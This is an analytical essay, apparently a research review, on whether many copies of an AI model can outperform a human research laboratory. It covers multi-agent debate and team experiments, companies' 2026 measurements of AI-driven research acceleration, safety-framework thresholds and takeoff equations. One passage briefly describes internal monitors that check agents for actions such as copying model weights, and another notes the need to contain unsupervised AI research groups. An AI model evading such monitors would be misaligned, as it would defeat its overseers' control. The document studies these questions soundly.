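| Answers from one model, highest figure (same source) | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The last column applies to a group of any size, as long as new members are as correlated as the old ones. On these figures, a million copies voting on a question are equivalent to at most about two independent voters.

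Voting can still help, because much of the correlation comes from some questions being harder than others. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and scatters its other answers among many wrong ones. One copy is usually wrong, but a vote among a thousand copies is almost certainly right. If the model instead gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, the vote is almost certainly wrong, and adding copies makes an error more likely. A large enough group of copies gives whichever answer the model gives most often, so voting corrects random errors but not a wrong answer that is more common than the right one.

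### Letting the copies talk

Human colleagues can persuade each other as well as vote, and a copy that has found a good argument could persuade the other copies. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this with groups of up to 30 copies of the same model. Most of the models they used were small and had openly available weights. Each copy answered a question, read the others' answers and revised its own twice. In one control condition the copies reread their own answers, and in the other they saw answers to unrelated questions.

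On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that debated gave the equivalent of fewer than two different answers, compared with about six in the control conditions. On hard multiple-choice questions, the copies already agreed before the debate, and 30 copies gave no more variety than one.

Debating copies corrected more errors than they introduced, and less variety is acceptable if the copies are converging on the truth. But most of the improvement apparently came from rechecking answers, which one copy can do alone. Rechecking without debate improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and adding debate changed accuracy by at most 3 points.

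Larger groups kept more independent answers only when they mixed different families of models; changing how the copies communicated did not have this effect. Even mixing has limits. Kohli's panel drew on seven families but was still equivalent to only about two independent votes.

A simple model shows why discussion can hurt a good team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, supposes that in each round of discussion a copy with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability *a*, and a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability *b*. If *p* is the share of copies that are right, then after one round it is

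*p* + (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*,

and over many rounds it approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*). If *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.1, for example, the share moves toward 75%. A group that starts at 60% improves to 66% after one round, but a group that starts at 85% falls to 81%. Better copies therefore need to be harder to talk out of a correct answer, or discussion will make them worse. The model assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same however many copies are right, which is probably too simple.

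### Teams against one agent with the same budget

Reports that AI teams beat single agents often compare a team with one quick answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for a fairer comparison. If *K* agents talk for *T* rounds, and each reads what the others wrote in the previous round, the discussion uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the combined length of prompt and answer. With five agents, two rounds and prompts as long as the answers, this comes to 10 + 20 × 0.5 = 20. The fair opponent is therefore one agent that answers 20 times and takes the most common answer. This is the AI version of a nominal group.

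In experiments by Choi and colleagues that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzed, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, five debating agents were right 71.5% of the time, and a simple vote among five separate answers was right 74.7% of the time. The vote also used less computation than the debate. Across nine published studies, AI teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than a single model that could answer repeatedly or had a matched budget. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave each side the same number of thinking tokens and found that one agent did at least as well as a team. They expect teams to catch up when a single agent has trouble using everything in its context, the text it can draw on at one time.

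Most of these tests gave every agent the same information, so the agents had nothing new to tell each other, whereas scientists in a laboratory know different things. Suppose three agents each know the result of a different coin toss and must work out whether the total number of heads is odd. Any two of them can only guess, but all three together can answer with certainty.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a task of this general kind, where each agent held part of the evidence. The debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options. The test used one openly available model, so stronger models may do better, but the result shows that copies don't automatically combine what they know.

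### Dividing the work

Voting and debate leave out the division of labor in a laboratory, where people work on different parts of a problem. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The agents in a team worked separately, talked to one another, reported to a lead agent, or both talked to one another and reported to a lead. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

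| Task | Change in average score from one agent to a team |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% to +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

The ranges cover the four team structures. In financial analysis, agents could look into different sources at the same time, and the average score rose from 35% to 63% with a lead agent. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

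Kim and colleagues gave the single agent and the teams roughly the same budget by capping the total number of steps, so a single agent got more steps than each member of a team. They did not match tokens, and by their measure of coordination overhead, a team with a lead agent was 285% above the single agent. A lack of computing power is therefore an unlikely explanation for the teams' losses, but extra computing may explain some of their gain in financial analysis.

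Teams of agents tended to do worse than one agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold is approximate, because the statistical model behind it explains only a little over a third of the variation. The result still suggests that teams help most with work that one copy can't yet do reliably, which includes much of frontier research but not its routine parts.

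Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a team in which a lead agent split a research question among several others, which searched for information at the same time. According to ZenML's *building production multi agent research systems with claude*, the team did 90.2% better than a single agent on Anthropic's own tests. But the team's lead agent used the same model as the single agent, and token use explained 80% of the differences in performance. The system also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The published comparison doesn't establish that the single agent was allowed as many tokens as the team, so much of the gain may have come from using more of them. Even then, splitting up the search could be a useful way to use more tokens, since one agent can only read so much before its context fills up.

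Coordinating more agents also takes more tokens. In the web development tasks of *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. In larger teams, total token use grew faster than the number of agents.

Some of this trouble resembles the trouble in human organizations. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues examined more than 1,600 records of work by AI teams built with seven software frameworks, and identified 14 kinds of failure. According to *ToMAS* (2026), most of the failures came from unclear instructions and poor coordination rather than from weak models. For example, agents lost track of what the others knew or were supposed to do. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' warning that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically"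 if their structure is bad. A list of failures can't show whether one agent with the same budget would have failed less often, but it suggests that a company with excellent AI researchers would still have to work out how to organize them.

### Training a model to work in a team

AI systems might learn to organize themselves. Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, had a model improve both its teamwork and its own weights. They used Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model, in a cycle with four steps:

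1. The model writes a plan for a team of its own copies, which sets each copy's role, the order of work and what each copy must hand back.
2. The copies carry out the plan on a research task. The model compares the result with the best one so far and revises the plan.
3. The copies carry out the best plan many times, and the model ranks the results and trains on the records of the top ones.
4. The trained model takes over every job in the next cycle.

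After two cycles, the model scored 1.2 to 1.6 times as much per output token on four research benchmarks as it did before training. This isn't evidence that a team beats a single agent. Lee and colleagues also compared the results that teams and single agents produced for training. Outside AI judges preferred the teams' work 85% of the time, but the teams used about 2.4 times as many tokens. In the ten pairs where both sides wrote a similar amount, the judges still preferred the teams' work 80% of the time, which is encouraging but a very small sample.

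The benchmark gains are also less impressive in detail. On MLR-Bench, where the model must write a complete machine-learning paper, the average score rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10, mainly because the trained model finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31 and unfinished papers score zero. The finished papers scored slightly lower than before. The model delegated no work to copies in these runs. Scores on two software benchmarks fell slightly.

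The model's behavior changed most clearly on the kinds of research task it had practiced. Before training, it successfully handed work to a copy in 1 of 110 runs. After two cycles, it did so in 87 of 110, without being told to form a team. Its judgments of which result was better also agreed with those of the outside judges 93% of the time, up from 73%.

So part of the coordination problem may be a lack of practice, which developers can fix. However, the self-improvement in this experiment involved outside help. Lee and colleagues designed the cycle and gave the lead copy detailed rules, such as to check every report before building on it and to give each worker one job that it could finish. A stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote the tasks.

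### Large projects and the case for groups

Experiments on small tasks might miss what a very large group of agents can do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), mentions an AI port of Bun, a JavaScript toolkit with 500,000 lines of code, from the programming language Zig to Rust in under two weeks. It also mentions a single batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check.

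This is far more output than a small human team could produce in the time, but these brief mentions don't show how many agents shared the work or how closely people directed them. People had already written Bun, so its behavior defined what the new version had to do, and the AI could test one version against the other. In mathematics, a proof checker similarly checks whether each step is valid. Both projects suit a group of copies unusually well, because the work divides into parts and software can catch the mistakes that the copies share. Choosing a direction for AI research doesn't divide up this way, and software can't catch the copies' shared mistakes about which direction to choose.

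Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large human organizations, so their definition includes something like the organization threshold. They describe four ways to get from human-level AI to superintelligence: scaling up existing methods, finding new ones, recursive improvement, and combining many AI systems into a collective.

Their cost estimates suggest that the collective might be the easiest of these, because a developer could eventually afford an enormous number of copies of its model without knowing how to build a better one. They conservatively expect the cost of running a given AI system to fall at least fourfold a year as chips and software improve. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. If investment in chips also kept growing, total effective computing could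 grow ten-billionfold in a decade. A company could then run more copies than there are people on Earth for every copy it can run now.

The copies would supply a lot of labor if there were enough chips for their experiments, but at the correlations measured so far, they would add very little independent judgment. Whether ordinary copies together can outperform a laboratory therefore depends on how much of the laboratory's success comes from judgment that no single copy has.

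### What copies have and what they lack

Singer and Garzino Demo argue that group work has fewer drawbacks for AI agents than for people. That seems right for recruitment, training and conflicts of interest, where Forethought and Bostrom also expected copies to do better.

Copies are less certain to share context. They have the same weights, but a copy doesn't know what another has just read or tried unless it is told. In their rules for the lead copy, Lee and colleagues warn that a worker sees only its instructions and the project's files. A developer can duplicate a copy along with everything in its context, as Forethought suggests, but the duplicates' contexts start to differ as soon as they do different work. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents' understanding of their shared environment overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Better shared records would help,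 but every copy would have to read more.

The main thing copies lack is a colleague who learned the subject differently and so gets stuck in different places, as different searchers do in Hong and Page's ring model. Different experiences could make up for some of this lack. If one copy spends a month working on training data and another spends it on chips, they will know different things at the end, although they may still share the same blind spots. A company could also give some of the work to other companies' models, which would probably help a little.

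The copies' lack of rival interests is also a disadvantage, because scientists who compete have a reason to look for mistakes in each other's work. A company that relied on copies would have to assign some of them to do this.

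## What AI companies have measured: tasks, teams and whole laboratories

Experiments on small groups of agents provide only limited evidence about what happens in a laboratory with thousands of staff. In 2026, leading AI companies began to publish figures from their own research organizations, and Anthropic let an outside evaluator examine its data. Some of these figures describe single tasks, where good results don't guarantee that the laboratory as a whole will work faster. Others describe AI's share of a laboratory's work, and a few describe how fast a whole laboratory improves its models.

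### Single tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI is therefore claiming that the system can do certain tasks, not that it can replace a researcher.

OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that in October agents working without help completed 46% of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that agents succeeded 79% of the time at checking on training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing inference code, the code that runs a finished model.

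For the success rates in its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier estimate how long each task would take a person and decide whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may inflate the rates, since research that is hard to judge is probably also hard to do. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and presumably avoid those they expect an agent to fail. But if they give harder tasks to better agents, the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve.

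An agent's success rate on single tasks is a poor guide to its success on whole projects. If a project consists of five tasks in a row and an agent has an independent 46% chance of completing each one, it will complete the project unaided only 0.46^5 ≈ 2% of the time. At 79% per task, it will do so 31% of the time. In practice, people step in when something goes wrong. OpenAI found that over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. Successes that involved human help are weak evidence about how a laboratory without people would perform.

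Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a stricter standard in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against what it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

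On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. That preference would be especially harmful in a laboratory staffed by copies of one model, which would both produce the research and judge it. Epoch studies AI and doesn't build frontier models, so its work only roughly resembles a laboratory's.

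The result closest to the individual threshold comes from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The rise is striking because the experiment tests research taste. But the human choice was presumably least reliable at these difficult points. Choosing the next step is also easier than choosing the project, because someone has already decided what the research is for.

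### AI's share of the work

In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August. Globaia, a group that makes data visualizations, explains how Anthropic arrived at this number:

1. Anthropic listed 378 kinds of task that go into building its models, such as planning experiments and repairing failed training runs.
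2. Each month, Claude rated how much of each task AI had done, on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated).
3. A task counted as led by Claude if Claude took a high-level request and did most of the work, and a person approved the result.

Claude's share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. By then, AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of the work but had fully automated none of it.

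Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with those of its staff. The ratings matched exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time, so the scale is evidently hard to apply. Even a one-level error can change whether a task counts toward the 26%. Rating errors probably don't explain the rise since March, unless they changed a great deal in those five months.

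Anthropic's reported gains in code output look even larger. In June 2026, *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. According to Infobae's October 2026 article on a securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level.

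AI can write a large share of the code while adding only a little to research. If an engineer keeps writing 100 lines a day and AI adds another 900, AI writes 90% of the code. The engineer's productivity could be anywhere from almost unchanged, if the new lines are nearly worthless, to ten times higher, if they are as useful as the old ones. In October 2025, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed that a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. The reasoning still applies, but the guess may be too low now because models have improved greatly since then.

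Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that if the part of an engineer's job that isn't coding is a strict bottleneck, Amdahl's law limits even how much code the engineer can produce. An eightfold increase would be possible only if coding had taken at least seven-eighths of the engineer's time. Since that seems unlikely, engineers have probably changed what they write. They may now use code to test ideas they would once have rejected after some thought. One reader of Kwa's post described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

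Another reader, commenting on Redwood Research's blog, thought the "fraction of work done by AIs" was a nearly useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. This seems too harsh, because although the fraction can't measure how much faster research goes, Anthropic's ratings do indicate which kinds of work still depend on people.

OpenAI's September report also found that, by mid-August, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every human workday. If an agent's day were as valuable as a person's, the organization would have 4.1 times its human labor. That would make research about 1.5 times as fast with a parallelization exponent of 0.3, or about 2.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7. But this comparison covers only how long the agents ran, and an agent can run all day without accomplishing anything useful.

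### The pace of a whole laboratory

The most direct evidence about a whole laboratory comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees.

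METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's benchmark index. The scores of Anthropic's models on that index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterward, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

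The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and adding other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. According to Globaia, METR says 1.4 is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. In the first case, some of the speedup would presumably be Anthropic catching up.

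METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It roughly guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, while other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. This estimate calls for caution because Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* describes an earlier change of almost the same size, when the field's best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch links that change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, and AI was then doing very little AI research. A better training method can therefore nearly double the pace without any self-improvement.

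Outsiders can't easily check METR's attribution, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

If METR is right, the pace doubled well before AI reached the organization threshold. METR found that AI was mainly helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". This is the strongest evidence so far that there is no single threshold. It is weaker evidence about whether people will remain useful, since it covers one company over about a year.

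In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind saw no significant speedup in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organizational investment.

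A month later, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't strictly contradict the October statement. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. If improvements are getting harder to find, such help could be a major factor by keeping progress from slowing, without making it faster than before. A company can also release models more often without improving them faster. Still, the October statement deserves more weight because it rests on a measurement, while the November one comes from an interview with an executive.

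### Where the extra labor goes

One reason a laboratory whose AI writes most of the code may not move faster is that people still have to review the changes. About 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If AI produces ten times as many changes but people can only handle twice as many, the rest have to wait or go in unchecked.

Companies can automate some of the checking. According to Globaia, about 30,000 agents were running at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. One monitor checked every action before it ran, and another flagged about 100,000 records a week, of which people looked at about 50. But these monitors check for harmful behavior, such as an agent copying a model's weights, not whether an experimental result is real or matters.

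Computing power is another possible limit. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of chips had also grown a lot, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

A security restriction at OpenAI gave a rough indication of how scarce chips are. In August, the company required researchers to run its Astra model only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly moved other models onto the freed chips, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so they apparently had plenty of experiments waiting. When experiments are already waiting for chips, adding researchers can improve the choice of experiments but can't do much to increase their number.

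METR nevertheless saw no clear bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms at Anthropic over the next 12 months. It changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and acknowledged it might be missing something.

The last reason is that people still choose the direction. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. The output grew in every phase between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small part of it. Output is a poor measure of planning, because a decision that occupies a laboratory for six months may fit in a paragraph. Epoch, which developed this classification, reached a similar conclusion by rating 62 research tasks, though it calls the ratings best guesses. In these ratings, AI already leads in writing code, launching runs and reviewing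 code, but it only helps people think when they choose what to work on, allocate computing power or decide what to release. Those last three tasks are largely what turns a collection of researchers into an organization.

### What the safety frameworks count

AI companies publish safety frameworks that commit them to stronger precautions when their models reach certain capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have all included thresholds for automated AI research, but in different units.

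| Framework | Threshold | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | An individual assistant |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | An individual, or a rate |
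| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same total cost | A team |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | A rate |
| Anthropic, 2025, lower level | AI can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | An individual |
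| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | A rate |

In its "Critical" level, OpenAI treats a superhuman research scientist as an early sign of fully automated research and producing models five times as fast as a later one. That makes sense only if the first leads to the second, which people who emphasize organizations dispute. A laboratory could have such a scientist for a long time without reaching that pace, particularly if chips were scarce.

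Google DeepMind's automation threshold comes closest to the organization threshold. It is probably easier to reach, though, because an AI that could replace any one team might still be unable to replace all of them at once. The cost condition is useful because without it, a system could pass by using far more computing power than the team's salaries would buy.

A threshold based on a rate doesn't require deciding what AI must outperform. It can also cover acceleration that starts while people still do much of the work. In 2026, METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking this possibility. The report also relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR had earlier found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

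Rates are hard to measure, however, as Anthropic's case shows. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The same week, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues from METR's findings that Anthropic has already met it.

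Cotra's reading is reasonable if METR's central estimate is right, but that estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, so we can't tell from it whether the factor has reached 2. The policy's threshold is also for overall capabilities, while METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks. Crossing the threshold would show that AI speeds up research a lot, but it wouldn't show that AI could run the laboratory.

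### Testing the organization threshold directly

Comparing two full-sized laboratories for a year would cost billions of dollars, but a company could run a smaller version. It would set aside three equal clusters of chips for three months and give each the same small model, the same data and the same goal of finding a training method that improves the model. People alone would work on one cluster, AI agents alone on another, and people and agents together on the third. The agents would have to run on their own cluster's chips so that all three groups had the same total computing power.

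Each group would have to choose its own projects, divide the work, allocate its chips and decide when to abandon an idea, because these decisions are most of what distinguishes a laboratory from its researchers. At the end, outsiders would use each group's method to train a larger model and measure that model on tests that none of the groups had seen.

The natural score is how much less computing power the new method needs to reach the old method's performance. Suppose, with invented figures, that the human group's method is 1.5 times as efficient as the old one and the AI group's is 1.3 times as efficient. Because such gains multiply, the AI group's pace relative to the human group's is

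ln 1.3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 0.65.

The AI group would work at about two-thirds of the human pace, below the organization threshold. If it later matched the human pace but the mixed group was still faster, AI would have crossed the threshold while people remained worth employing. A fourth cluster with only one copy of the AI could show how much the other copies add.

The test would have to be repeated, because one lucky idea could decide a three-month contest. Three months of work on a small model also may not show whether a group can carry a research program through to a frontier model. And people who have used agents every day for a year might work unusually badly without them, which would make the AI group look better than it is.

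Evaluators already have trouble with much easier measurements. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, and by April 2026 METR considered its own estimates unreliable for tasks longer than about 16 hours. A three-month contest would not need a long list of ever harder tasks, because the groups would set their own. But an AI group would be doing AI research with nobody directing it, so the company would need to contain the group's work before it could safely measure the group's ability.

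## What the choice of threshold does to takeoff forecasts

Anyone forecasting takeoff has to estimate when it will start and how fast AI will improve afterward. A higher threshold means a later start but not necessarily slower progress after that, because whatever kept AI below the threshold, such as copies that make the same mistakes, may not keep holding it back.

### The research equation

Economists often model research with an equation in which more researchers speed up progress, while past progress makes further progress harder. A simple version for AI software is

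growth rate of *A* = *c* × *n*^λ × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, *n* is the number of researchers working at once, λ is the parallelization exponent and *c* is a constant. The exponent *β* measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If *β* is 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast with the same staff.

Once AI does all the research, better software also means more researchers. If a company uses each doubling of *A* to run twice as many copies on the same chips, *n* grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ − *β*). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than *β*, that is, if the ratio *r* = λ/*β* is above 1. Forethought calls this acceleration on a fixed supply of chips a software intelligence explosion.

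Researchers can estimate *r* without measuring λ and *β* separately. If software and research effort both grew at steady rates, *r* is the number of times software doubled for each doubling of effort. Forethought compared the two growth rates in several areas of computer science and concluded that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put *r* above 1. In image recognition, for example, the computing needed to run a system of a given accuracy fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. For training efficiency in computer vision, Epoch AI estimated an *r* of about 1.4.

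Small differences in *r* matter a lot. Suppose that *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5, and that the first doubling of software quality takes six months. Each doubling then takes 13% less time than the one before, and the tenth takes less than two months. If *λ* is instead 0.4 and *β* is 0.6, *r* is about 0.67 and the tenth doubling takes 21 months.

These estimates come from human researchers, though, and copies of one AI may have a lower λ because they repeat one another's ideas. If *β* stays at 0.4 but λ falls from 0.6 to 0.3, *r* falls from 1.5 to 0.75. A company could then replace its whole staff with AI and still see progress slow after the initial jump. It could avoid this by using better software to make each copy faster or more insightful, since λ reduces only the benefit of adding copies.

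### One fast researcher against a thousand people

A simple formula separates speed from numbers:

output = *s* × *n*^λ

where *s* is serial speed, or how fast each researcher works. Suppose that an AI is exactly as skilled as each of 1,000 people, and that everyone has enough chips. One copy working alone matches the whole group when its speed reaches 1,000^λ times that of a person. The table also gives the time it would take to get there from human speed. All the figures are illustrative.

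| λ | Speed one copy needs | Time if speed grows tenfold a year | Time if speed grows threefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8 times human speed | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.5 | 32 times | 1.5 years | 3.1 years |
| 0.7 | 126 times | 2.1 years | 4.4 years |

If the company can run 1,000 copies from the first day, and they work together as well as people do, the gap disappears for any value of λ. AI could therefore reach the individual and organization thresholds years apart or at the same time, depending on how well the copies work together.

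Someone who thinks large groups are very inefficient should expect one fast AI to catch up with a laboratory fairly soon, but shouldn't expect much from running a million copies. At λ = 0.3, a million copies produce only eight times as much as a thousand. They can consistently expect a lot from the copies only if the inefficiency is peculiar to people, as Yudkowsky thought it mostly was.

Copies might also cooperate worse than people. If λ is 0.5 for people and 0.3 for copies, 1,000 copies produce a quarter as much as 1,000 people. The company could make up the difference by making each copy four times faster or by running 100,000 copies, which is within Forethought's estimate of what a developer could afford.

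The distinction between speed and numbers also affects how to interpret the doubling of progress that METR found at Anthropic. Cotra argues that AI must have sped up the company's researchers much more than twofold. Some of the progress comes from larger training runs, which AI did not accelerate, so algorithms must have improved about two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips for their experiments, and if chips and labor matter equally, labor has to increase by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's rough guess for the present is tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, but people aren't very good at estimating this.

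Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher gets ten days of work done for every day outside. To match that speedup by adding staff, a company would need 100 times as many people at λ = 0.5 and more than 2,000 times as many at λ = 0.3. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much no matter how many people it hired.

### A ceiling on working in parallel

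In the research equation, enough people could achieve any rate of progress, because *n*^λ has no upper limit. The economist Trammell (2026) thinks this is implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, build and test each improvement, usually over several rounds.

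Trammell, who works at Epoch AI, therefore adds another quantity, parallelization technology, to the model. It includes anything that helps researchers divide work into useful pieces, do the pieces at the same time and put the results together. An accurate simulator of the factory would count, since engineers could test many changes at once, and so would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. Effective research is the smaller of the available research inputs and the amount of input that parallelization technology can put to use. If the best available methods can use at most 10,000 researchers, a million copies get no more done than 10,000.

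What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast this ceiling rises. Trammell describes three cases:

1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as effective research inputs grow. The ceiling doesn't matter, and the standard equation gives the right answer.
2. It improves more slowly than research inputs grow, but faster than the technological frontier advances. An explosion still happens, but more slowly.
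3. It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Forethought's evidence is therefore necessary but not sufficient for predicting an explosion. In Trammell's model too, there would be no explosion on a fixed supply of chips if software had improved more slowly than research effort grew. Software has probably improved faster, so the outcome depends on the ceiling, which researchers have barely studied.

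Trammell expects AI to raise the ceiling a lot at first, since copies should be easier to coordinate than people. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a million researchers would still each need something useful to do.

Part of this problem is that copies have correlated biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein. He calls the present lack of diversity a severe limitation but expects developers to overcome it, since they can change a neural network much more easily than a brain. AI teams could eventually be more diverse than human ones, but rewording prompts hardly increased the number of different ideas in the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, so changes to training would have to work much better.

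Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, more efficient to train. Researchers could see at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size.

Trammell notes that a large group may also slow down because it has already found the easy improvements. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same improvement could avoid this problem. If 100 agents take ten hours and 10,000 agents take two and a half, then a hundred times as many agents work four times faster, so λ is about 0.3. This test would probably overstate how well copies work in parallel on research as a whole, because it would use results that are easy to check, such as whether a model trains faster, and research also involves choices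 of direction that nobody can check quickly.

A ceiling like this needn't delay the organization threshold. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back, rather than a shortage of ways to use them, so a few thousand copies of a good AI researcher could probably match a laboratory without reaching the ceiling. They might reach it soon afterward, when the company tries to run millions.

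### Computing power

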